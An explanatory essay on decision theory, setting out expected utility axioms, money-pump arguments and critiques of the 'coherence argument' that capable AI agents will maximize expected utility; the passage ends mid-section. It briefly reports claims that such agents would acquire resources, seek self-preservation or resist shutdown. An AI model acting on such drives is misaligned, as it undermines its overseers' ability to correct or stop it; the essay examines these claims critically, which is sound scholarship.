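# Does Rationality Limit What an Advanced Agent Can Prefer? Money Pumps, Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Modification

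## What does it mean to say that rationality limits what an agent can prefer?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, where an agent is anything that picks between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its standard account, expected utility theory, places no limits on what an agent may like, but requires its preferences to fit together in certain ways. Defenders of the theory often support this requirement by arguing that an agent whose preferences do not fit together will, in some situations, make choices that lead to a loss it could have avoided. Since 2007, several writers on artificial intelligence have used the same reasoning to predict that very capable machines will avoid such losses, and so will behave as expected utility theory describes.

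### Preferences and the four axioms

An agent ranks prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In an example from *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), leaving the umbrella at home might be a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A sure outcome is the simplest prospect, with probability 1 on a single outcome.

Theorists usually start from a single relation, "at least as preferred as", and use it to define preference and indifference. An agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as preferred as Y but Y is not at least as preferred as X. It is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other. Accounts differ on what a preference is. Bales, who wants to predict behaviour, treats it as a disposition to choose. The philosopher Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), treats it as a disposition to rank two prospects mentally if one compared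 them. On either view, the agent doesn't need a finished list of rankings. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which stores no table of sums but can work out any sum on request.

Expected utility theory attaches a number, a utility, to each outcome and scores a prospect by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(X) = \sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

A coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3. Decision theory uses utilities instead of pounds because people care about more than money, and because a second million usually matters less than the first.

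Four axioms lie behind the theory. Gustafsson gives an everyday violation of each.

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone might neither prefer an apple to an orange nor the orange to the apple, and yet not be indifferent, because adding a penny to the apple would still not settle the choice. This is a preferential gap.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and so is indifferent within each pair. But the same drinker can tell one lump from three, and prefers three.
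- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same. Many people would take $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, and would also take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both sides.
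- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates this by refusing any risk of death, however small, for the sake of the extra bar.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent likes one prospect at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The agent need not think in terms of these numbers, which are partly arbitrary because doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, leaves the ranking of prospects unchanged.

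The independence example shows how a violation rules out every possible utility function. Preferring the sure million requires

$$u(\$1\text{M}) > \tfrac12 u(\$3\text{M}) + \tfrac12 u(\$0).$$

Preferring the one-in-three chance of $3 million requires

$$\tfrac13 u(\$3\text{M}) + \tfrac23 u(\$0) > \tfrac23 u(\$1\text{M}) + \tfrac13 u(\$0).$$

Subtracting a third of u($0) from both sides of the second line and multiplying by 3/2 gives the first line with the inequality reversed. Ordinary caution about money cannot explain the pair of choices, because the algebra holds however little the extra two million is worth.

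### Money pumps and decision trees

So far nothing has shown that breaking an axiom is a mistake. The usual way to show this is with a money pump, a sequence of choices through which an agent's preferences lead it to a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Gustafsson opens with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because that pays a lot more. The academic prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate one for the same reason. The dean offers these three swaps in turn, for $20 each. The academic accepts them all and ends up with the original contract,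 $60 poorer. The field's term for this outcome is a "souring" of the first offer, which means the same thing but slightly worse.

The strategy can be dominated even if nobody pockets the money. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who brought these arguments into the discussion of AI, gave the example of a traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time in taxis.

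A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step, and non-forcing if they merely permit some of the steps. The preferences of the person who cannot rank the apple against the orange permit swapping the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the same apple with a small bruise, but they require neither swap. A trader who tried this pump might end up having only exchanged an orange for an apple.

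A money pump is also little evidence of bad preferences if the agent did not know which offers would follow, since it may have lost only because someone else was better informed. Gustafsson therefore counts only cases in which the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, and presents them as decision trees. In the tree below, which builds on the independence example, square brackets mark points where the agent chooses and round brackets mark points where chance determines what happens next.

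```
[1] --- take ticket D
 |
 +--- enter the draw --- (2) --- 1/3: nothing
                          |
                          +--- 2/3: [3] --- take $1M
                                     |
                                     +--- toss a coin for $3M
```

Ticket D pays $1,010,000 if the draw at point 2 comes out well, and nothing otherwise. So the agent can choose among three plans at the start: a two-in-three chance of $1,010,000, a two-in-three chance of $1 million, or a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Suppose it likes the last of these best, but would also take a sure $1 million over a coin toss for $3 million. Then its preferences are dynamically inconsistent, because it favours a plan now while foreseeing that it will later prefer to depart from it, without having learned anything unexpected.

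What such an agent does depends on how it chooses over time.

A naive chooser starts on the plan that now looks best without considering whether it will follow through. It enters the draw intending to toss the coin, survives the draw, and then takes the $1 million instead. Viewed from the start, this strategy gives it a two-in-three chance of $1 million, so it is dominated by ticket D, which offered the same chance of $1,010,000.

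A sophisticated chooser reasons back from the end, which is called backward induction. At point 3 it would take the million, so entering the draw gives it a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Ticket D is better, so the agent takes it. It avoids the dominated strategy but doesn't carry out the plan it liked most.

A resolute chooser plans to toss the coin and does so, even though at point 3 it would prefer the million if it had not made the plan.

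(The academic in the dean's office did something cruder than any of these, assessing each offer as if it were the only one. Gustafsson calls that myopic choice.)

Much of the dispute over money pumps is about whether resolute choice is rational. Gustafsson thinks it isn't. He holds that only the options still reachable are relevant to a choice, so a plan made earlier is irrelevant.

### The coherence argument

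The version of this reasoning that concerns advanced agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add that such agents will behave dangerously, for example by acquiring resources or resisting shutdown.

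The claim goes back to Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), which argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on economics, and that four drives come with it: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He followed this in 2008 with a better-known paper on "the basic AI drives". The text of his talk on the subject, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), makes a very strong form of the claim. It says that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule, or else it is open to exploitation, meaning that it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values.

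Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, popularized the argument in the Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. No fixed rate of exchange between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades, and she has lost three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky presents this link between inconsistent trade-offs and waste as one instance of a "large family of coherence theorems", all of which point towards probabilities and utilities.

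The essay is more guarded than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky notes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation and that his own demonstrations are not proofs. He offers expected utility as an "interim answer" to how a capable machine would look to humans, by default and at least approximately. His reason is that if a very intelligent system wastes resources in ways too subtle for people to notice, they may as well model it as coherent.

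Bales sets out the argument in a way that is more useful to anyone who wants to test it. His version requires a separate exploitability argument for each of the four axioms, instead of one premise about what happens to non-maximizers. The representation theorem then implies that an agent satisfying all four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales also adds a requirement missing from the two-premise version, that knowing a system acts this way should help someone predict what it will do.

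### What the cited theorems establish

Many writers have cited the first premise as settled mathematics. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the theorems they cite in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and concludes that none of them amounts to the premise.

| Result | What it establishes | What the first premise would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them | A link between breaking an axiom and a dominated strategy |
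| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same link |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation theorem of this type | The same link |
| Dutch book arguments | An opponent can sell an agent bets that guarantee a net loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or when it revises them by the wrong rule | Some constraint on preferences |
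| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | A constraint on preferences, and a link to dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that rules out no circumstance | A reason to think the agent's preferences are complete and transitive |

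People cite the Dutch book results because they involve sure losses. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The agent values the deal at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. The fault lies entirely in its beliefs. Correcting them would still leave it free to have circular preferences over fruit, or no preference at all between apples and oranges.

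Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to establishing the premise, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind his illustrations. But its proof describes each policy by a list of numbers giving its utility in each possible circumstance. It then finds a probability distribution by drawing a plane that separates the available policies from those that would beat the chosen one. The proof does not apply to an agent with preferential gaps, because no single number can represent how much that agent values an outcome.

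Omohundro had offered his own derivation, meant to start from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooks continuity and also completeness, which leads him to mistake a ban on cycles for full transitivity. The confusion was widespread. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve exploitation, yet even *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's argument, describes it as a proof that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is exploitable.

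Thornley's title annoyed people, and one critic argued in the comments that the theorems are real and plainly bear on whether an agent is coherent. The critic pointed out that Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting also rests on assumptions one can question, yet nobody concludes that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Another suggested a looser definition, on which a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property. Others objected that most of the writers on Thornley's list had never claimed that every advanced AI must be an expected utility maximizer.

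On the looser definition, such theorems exist, and some start from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price $A(w, w')$, positive or negative, that it would pay to move from any world $w$ to any other world $w'$, and suppose that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, it must demand payment to go from $w_3$ back to $w_1$, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. This proves something about the agent's preferences, but it only rules out cycles, and it assumes completeness by assuming a price for every pair of worlds.

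The critics seem to be right about the word. Thornley more or less concedes this, but replies that the first premise is false whatever the theorems are called, which also seems right. A more ambitious reply is to supply the missing assumption by finding a money pump that exploits preferential gaps, then apply the complete class theorem to whatever is left. That may or may not work, but it gives up the claim that the mathematics alone settles the question. The case has to rest on money-pump arguments for each axiom, and those arguments depend on further assumptions about how agents plan and what they foresee.

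Gustafsson offers the most careful set of money-pump arguments. He finds what he regards as compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and he has "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. His arguments for full transitivity, for continuity and for the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness, so without that axiom they fail in their present form. His arguments against cycles and for a weaker form of independence do not assume it.

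### Requirement or forecast, form or content

Gustafsson and Omohundro use similar stories to reach different conclusions. Gustafsson's conclusion is normative. He argues that an agent with certain preferences is irrational, and his argument needs two principles besides the pump itself. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational should not depend on luck. So it doesn't matter how likely the agent is to meet a trader like the dean, and Gustafsson says explicitly that he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful.

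A forecast of what advanced agents will prefer depends heavily on how likely they are to be exploited. Bales points out that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefit, so a process that shapes a system for competence may leave in place a weakness that nobody will ever exploit. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that options an agent can no longer reach make no difference to what it is *rational* to choose. A forecast that advanced agents will have complete preferences has to assume that such options will make no difference to what those agents *actually* choose, and someone could build an agent for which they do.

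So either claim could be true without the other. Rationality might require complete preferences, while capable systems keep gaps in theirs that never harm them. Or gaps might be rational, but capable systems might lack them because their designers trained them to maximize a single score.

The axioms limit how an agent's preferences fit together. Gustafsson calls expected utility theory a "structural requirement", and Arbital's essay makes the same point with pizza. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions will pay for a series of trades that ends with the topping they started with. Any of the six strict orderings of the three toppings would prevent this, and the argument doesn't favour one over another. Similarly, a hospital administrator who counts a child's life as worth five grandparents' lives can be as coherent as one who counts them equally.

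This separation of form from content depends on what counts as a difference between outcomes. The academic in the dean's office might protest that holding a contract after paying for it needlessly is a different and much worse outcome than simply holding it. If every such distinction is allowed, no pattern of choice breaks any axiom, because describing the outcomes more finely will always remove the conflict. Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as different only where a rational agent could care about the difference, and that already restricts what an agent may want.

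## Can an agent with circular preferences be exploited if it sees the trades coming?

The academic who paid the dean $60 for a contract already in hand treated each offer as if it were the last, but an agent with circular preferences can be exploited even if it knows the whole list of offers in advance. By the 1990s, many decision theorists thought that a little foresight would protect such an agent, and it took more than one attempt to show clearly that they were wrong.

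Circular preferences can arise without any obvious mistake. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), retells an example about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. The second box has a noticeably nicer blue than the first, the third has a noticeably nicer green than the second, and the first has a noticeably nicer red than the third. The buyer can't see any other differences in shade. Someone who prefers whichever box looks better in one colour and the same in the others will prefer the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Cutting across a lawn can produce a longer cycle. Each extra crossing saves time and does no visible harm, so it always looks like an improvement, but enough crossings ruin the grass.

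### The classic pump and the reply from foresight

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds A and has 100 units of money. A trader offers C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges one unit each time.

| Trades made | What the agent holds | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 1 | C | 99 |
| 2 | B | 98 |
| 3 | A | 97 |

The agent prefers each row to the one above it, even after paying the fee, so it takes all three trades if it considers them one at a time. It then has what it started with but is three units poorer.

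This assumes that the agent's preferences are strong enough that it would pay a fee to act on them. Gustafsson defends the assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments* by arguing that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to give up something to get it. Otherwise an agent could keep its circular preferences and refuse to pay for anything.

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that an agent that sees where the trades are heading can stop trading. Backward induction shows where it would stop. If the agent reached the third offer with B and 98 units, it would trade, because it prefers A and 97. So at the second offer, trading leads to A and 97, while refusing leaves it with C and 99. It would refuse, because it prefers C to A and would also have more money. The first offer is therefore a choice between A with 100 units and C with 99.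 The agent accepts, declines the second offer, and ends up with something it prefers to what it had.

If refusing a trade ends the trading, a money pump can't exploit an agent with circular preferences that foresees the trades, however many rounds there are. The agent can always keep what it started with by refusing the first trade, and it correctly predicts where accepting that trade would lead. It will therefore accept only if it prefers the end result to what it started with.

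### A trader who keeps coming back

Rabinowicz had earlier defended the foresight reply, but in 1997 he noticed that it depends heavily on the trader giving up after a refusal. If the trader instead repeats any refused offer at the next stage, and there are three stages in all, the outcome depends only on how many offers the agent accepts. The table above gives the outcome for each number.

At the last stage the agent accepts the offer, since it prefers the next row down and no more offers will follow. At the middle stage it knows it will accept the last offer, so accepting now means one more trade in total than refusing. It again prefers the next row down, so it accepts. At the first stage, accepting leads to three trades and refusing leads to two. The agent prefers A with 97 units to B with 98, so it accepts, and then accepts twice more. It knew that three refusals would have left it with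 A and all its money.

The result holds for any number of stages and cycles of any length, provided the fees never reverse a preference. This is because accepting now always leads to one more trade in total, which the agent always prefers.

It also matters that the trader offers only two options at a time. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the trades are unnecessary, because an agent choosing once from A, B and C will be dissatisfied whatever it picks. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between two options need not settle what someone wants from a larger set. Levy borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. With all three available, Maurice might be quite content with Rome. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the agent can make a rational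 choice from the whole set. The persistent trader exploits benign cycles as easily as any others, because the agent never gets to choose from the whole set.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

Backward induction requires the agent to predict its choices at every point in the tree, including points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Game theorists had long objected that an agent at such a point would have some evidence of its own irrationality, and so reason to doubt that it would choose rationally from then on.

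Gustafsson shows how this doubt can defeat the persistent trader. Suppose the agent thinks that if it accepted the first offer, it would then turn down the next two against its own preferences, and end with C and 99 units. If it refuses the first offer, it expects to choose sensibly afterwards and end with B and 98, which it prefers. So it refuses. Refusing is now the rational move, and the foolish behaviour it predicted would occur only after an irrational acceptance, so its expectations are consistent. (The outcome is not a good one for the agent, which has paid two units for something it likes less than A. But it has not paid to get A back.)

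Rabinowicz thought the problem was manageable in short trees, because an agent firmly convinced of its own rationality could dismiss one or two lapses as isolated mistakes. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), answers that some agents lack such a firm conviction, and that two lapses in a row would be quite a coincidence. Dougherty also says Rabinowicz wrongly claims that only the final choice in the tree comes after an irrational move. This criticism seems unfair, since the quoted passage is about the classic pump, for which the claim is true. But the claim is false for the persistent trader's tree, so the objection still needs an answer.

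Dougherty's own answer avoids backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. The ice-cream seller announces three deals: Jones can trade a pint of vanilla and a small payment for a pint of strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. She can accept or refuse each deal independently of the others. Whatever she does later, the first deal changes her final holdings as follows.

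| Later deals | If she takes the first deal | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Takes only the chocolate | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Takes only the vanilla | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuses both | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

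In every row, taking the deal gives her one more pint of strawberry, one fewer of vanilla and a little less money, which she prefers. The other two deals work the same way. So she takes all three and ends with one pint of each, as before, but with less money. She doesn't need to trust her later self, because taking each deal is better for her whatever she does later.

This makes the argument less general. Jones has to rank the flavours the same way however many pints she owns, so someone whose preferences are circular over single pints but orderly over larger collections would escape. A and B must also come in units, which rules out careers and most other large choices. And her decisions must not influence one another. If taking the first deal would cause her to take the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare the top left of the table with the bottom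 right, and refuse. Dougherty thinks her decisions are independent enough if her choices don't change her preferences and she decides only on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that a bad choice now could damage her rationality later, and that an irrational Jones might turn a deal down precisely because she prefers to take it.

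### Paying up front

A better way round the problem is to design the tree so that the agent never needs to predict what it would do after a mistake. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) came close. The agent holds A and can swap it for B, then B for C, then C for A plus a bonus, and any refusal ends the trading. The agent prefers C even to A with the bonus, so it would stop at C. Foreseeing that, it would stop at B, and foreseeing that, it stays with A. Its own reasoning has led it to pass up free money, but nobody has taken anything from it, and Rabinowicz still believed that real exploitation needed a more vulnerable kind of tree.

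The 2020 pump shows that it doesn't. The agent again holds A, and the trader makes up to three offers, but this time accepting an offer ends the trading.

```
[1] --- pay one unit and keep A
 |
 +--- refuse: [2] --- swap A for B
               |
               +--- refuse: [3] --- swap A for C
                             |
                             +--- refuse: keep A for free
```

At point 3 the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. Refusing at point 2 therefore leads to C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would take B. Refusing at point 1 therefore leads to B. The agent prefers A to B even at the cost of one unit, so it pays. It knows that it could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but it also knows that if it refused the first, it would accept the second.

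In this tree, the move that backward induction recommends at each point also ends the problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such trees BI-terminating. For these trees it is enough to make the much weaker assumption that an agent that has made no irrational choice so far stays rational, and trusts itself to be rational at later points it can reach without an irrational choice. The proof is by contradiction.

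Suppose refusing were rational at both point 1 and point 2. The agent would then reach point 3 having made only rational choices, choose rationally again and take C. It could foresee this at point 2, so refusing there would mean getting C when it could have had B, which is irrational. Refusing therefore can't be rational at both points.

Now suppose refusing were rational at point 1. The agent would then reach point 2 having made no irrational choices, and it would take B. It could foresee this too, and it would rather pay one unit for A than have B. So refusing at point 1 is irrational after all, and the agent must pay.

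The proof doesn't cover how the agent would behave after an irrational choice, so it doesn't work against the persistent trader. Accepting this trader's first offer doesn't end the trading, and the agent has to know what would follow. If accepting were irrational, the agent might choose badly from then on, and Gustafsson's example depends on that possibility.

Rabinowicz had developed this defence of backward induction in *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998). Aumann proved a related result in *On the Centipede Game* (1998) for a game in which two players take turns and either can end play. If it is common knowledge that the players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach, the first player ends the game on the first move.

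The loss can be large. Suppose the agent would always pay one extra cent to move to the option it prefers, however much the options already cost. The trader can start by asking $1,000,000.02 to leave the agent with A. If it refuses, the next offer is B for a cent less, then C for a cent less than that, and so on down to C for one cent. The same reasoning leads the agent to pay the full amount at once. The tree has about a hundred million offers, so the fraud is impractical, but losing a single avoidable cent is enough for Gustafsson's argument.

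### What the result depends on

So foresight does not protect a sophisticated agent whose circular preferences stay fixed while it trades. If the agent gives up those preferences to avoid the loss, Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, because he was arguing against having them.

The most disputed assumption is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, that only the options an agent can still reach are relevant to how it should choose. An agent that could decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then do it, would keep A and its money. Under separability, the agent may remember every plan it ever made but gives those plans no weight, so a reader of Gustafsson isn't quite right to complain, in the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, that the assumption deprives the agent of a memory. Defenders of resolute choice think the agent should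 give its earlier plans weight.

Arif Ahmed proposes a different escape, self-regulation. Roughly, the agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to a result it would not have chosen from all the plans available at the start. Nobody would choose "A, minus one unit" when A is also available, so a self-regulating agent refuses the upfront offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction also applies to this agent, so refusing is irrational given its preferences. Ahmed answers that, rational or not, the agent has avoided exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant, and it is irrelevant to what rationality requires. But it matters for forecasting what advanced agents will prefer, because an agent that chose this way could keep its circular preferences without paying this trader.

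Gustafsson does have a pump for self-regulating agents. The agent holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C, each with a probability of one in three. The trader offers to go away for one unit. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then offers, for two units, to swap the prize for one the agent prefers: C in place of A, A in place of B, or B in place of C. The agent would accept any of these swaps. Refusing therefore leaves it with the same chances of A, B and C but two units poorer, so it does better to pay one unit at the start. Self-regulation can't help, because the agent prefers its original ticket to either result but can't avoid both.

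None of this shows that circular preferences are irrational unless exploitability is a sign of irrationality, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave that question open in their joint paper. In 2000 Rabinowicz had denied that exploitability is such a sign. He gave the analogy of a married couple who share their property. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, and her husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can sell the wife Y for X, sell the husband Z for Y, and sell the wife X for Z, taking a fee each time. The couple lose money although neither spouse's preferences are circular, and Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times can be in a similar position.

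The analogy seems weak here. The couple lose because they disagree, but the agent in the pump has the same preferences throughout, as Rabinowicz acknowledges, so only the cycle can be at fault. Rabinowicz's point about reasons is better. If someone has good grounds for each comparison, as the buyer of ornaments arguably does, then losses in some situations may not be enough to make the resulting preferences irrational. Gustafsson has to answer with his principle that rational preferences cannot force an agent into an irrational choice in any possible situation, and someone who finds the ornament buyer reasonable can reject that principle.

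### Preferences that are intransitive without being circular

Transitivity rules out more than cycles. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has just one strict preference, for three lumps of sugar over one, but still violates transitivity. The upfront pump doesn't work on this drinker because it requires a strict preference at each point.

Small charges can create the other preferences. Suppose one lump is free, two cost one cent and three cost two cents. The drinker prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same and one is cheaper, and prefers two to three for the same reason. The drinker also prefers three lumps to one, because the better taste is worth two cents. These preferences are circular, so the upfront pump works.

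This assumes that a small cost always breaks a tie, which is a limited form of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so a money pump that works against preferential gaps should work against it too.

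In 2010 he had proposed another method, which uses gambles instead of charges. A machine will produce one of three signals, and each of three tickets gives its holder a different cup for each signal.

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Compare ticket 1 with ticket 2. On red, ticket 1 gives the better cup, and on blue and green the drinker is indifferent. A dominance principle says that a gamble is preferable if its result is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case that has a positive probability. So the drinker should prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2. By the same reasoning ticket 2 beats ticket 3, thanks to green, and ticket 3 beats ticket 1, thanks to blue. The drinker now has circular preferences over tickets and will pay to keep ticket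 1. (If the signals are equally likely, all three tickets offer the same chances of each cup. An agent that cares only about those chances would be indifferent between the tickets, and would have to reject the dominance principle.)

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the reasoning but thinks it covers fewer cases than it appears to, because the agent's own beliefs determine which signals have positive probability. If the drinker is convinced that red will never come up, ticket 1 has no advantage over ticket 2, and the cycle disappears.

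Mongin's deeper objection is that events may change the agent's preferences. A rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso for next year and doesn't know how fit he will be. If he is in excellent shape, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in poor shape, equally horrendous. He will care which he climbs only if he is in fair shape, and even then he can distinguish only Mont Blanc from Gran Paradiso. Tickets that depend on his fitness therefore give him only one strict preference, but a cycle needs three. Using a roulette wheel instead doesn't obviously help, because he remains uncertain about his fitness whichever colour comes up. Mongin concludes that the argument is restricted in scope but not invalid.

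Gustafsson's principle that one possible situation is enough seems to greatly weaken both objections. The coffee drinker could face a machine whose three signals all seem possible, and the climber could face a roulette wheel on a day when he already knows that he is in fair shape. But the principle doesn't help predict how often intransitive agents will actually lose money, and for that purpose Mongin's restrictions still apply.

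## Must a capable agent be able to rank every pair of options?

Gustafsson's defence of transitivity depends on his defence of completeness, because he treats indifference that persists when a small cost is added to one option as if it were a preferential gap. Completeness is probably the axiom decision theorists have trusted least. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), in 1954 Leonard Savage was already discussing how hard it is to distinguish indifference from incompleteness, and Savage, Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler all argued that rationality does not require complete preferences.

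### Gaps and ties

An agent can choose between two options without preferring either, so completeness does not follow from the fact, often cited in its defense, that everyone chooses in the end. An agent that lacks a preference may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and Thornley tells these apart by slightly improving one of the options. Someone choosing between two pots of ten one-dollar bills is presumably indifferent, because adding an eleventh bill to either pot would make them prefer it. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album has a preferential gap if they still have no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

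An agent has a gap between options X and Y when neither $X \succsim Y$ nor $Y \succsim X$ holds, where $\succsim$ means "at least as preferred as". Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this definition alone doesn't make gaps behave differently from ties. If every tie in an expected utility maximizer's preferences became a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit. So he stipulates that a gap, unlike a tie, survives at least some sourings, which are changes that make one option slightly worse. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so that if the gap survives a souring of X, it also survives a souring of Y.

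The dollar test relies on a limited form of transitivity. If a person were indifferent between the egg and the album, and preferred the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, transitivity would require them to prefer the egg with a dollar to the album. When the dollar doesn't settle the choice, the person might have a gap in their preferences, or might have complete but intransitive preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. It concludes that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the preferences are complete.

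Some gaps in an agent's preferences come from practical limits. *Constructive Decision Theory* mentions options whose properties are obscure, lack of time and the computation needed to compare them. Faster and better-informed agents should have fewer of these gaps. It is less clear that intelligence would help someone who values both family history and fine jewellery but has no way to weigh one against the other.

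### The single-souring pump

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang described the simplest money pump against gaps. The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A-), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them.

```
[1] --- keep the egg (A)
 |
 +--- give it up: [2] --- take the album (B)
                   |
                   +--- take the egg minus a dollar (A-)
```

At point 1 the agent doesn't prefer the egg (A) to the album, so it may give up the egg. At point 2 it doesn't prefer the album to A-, so it may take A-. If it does both, it ends with A- when it could have had A, even though it knew the whole decision tree in advance. But the pump is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences also allowed it to take the album at point 2.

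Gustafsson argues that the agent is irrational to give up the egg at point 1, even if it goes on to take the album. His argument has five steps:

1. Giving up the egg and then taking A- is an irrational sequence of choices, because the agent pays for something it could have had for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. Otherwise there would be no moment at which the agent did anything wrong.
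3. Taking A- at point 2 is not irrational. The egg is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer the album to A-.
4. So the irrational choice must be giving up the egg.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent happens to do afterwards. So giving up the egg is irrational whatever the agent does at point 2.

An agent that accepts this reasoning keeps the egg and avoids the pump, but its caution makes it exploitable in a longer decision tree. A-- stands for the egg minus two dollars and B- for the album minus one dollar. We assume that the agent still can't rank the egg against the album after any of these deductions.

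```
[1] --- pay a dollar and keep the egg (A-)
 |
 +--- refuse: [2] --- take the egg minus two dollars (A--)
               |
               +--- refuse: [3] --- take the album (B)
                             |
                             +--- refuse: [4] --- take the album minus a dollar (B-)

|

+--- keep the egg for free (A)
```

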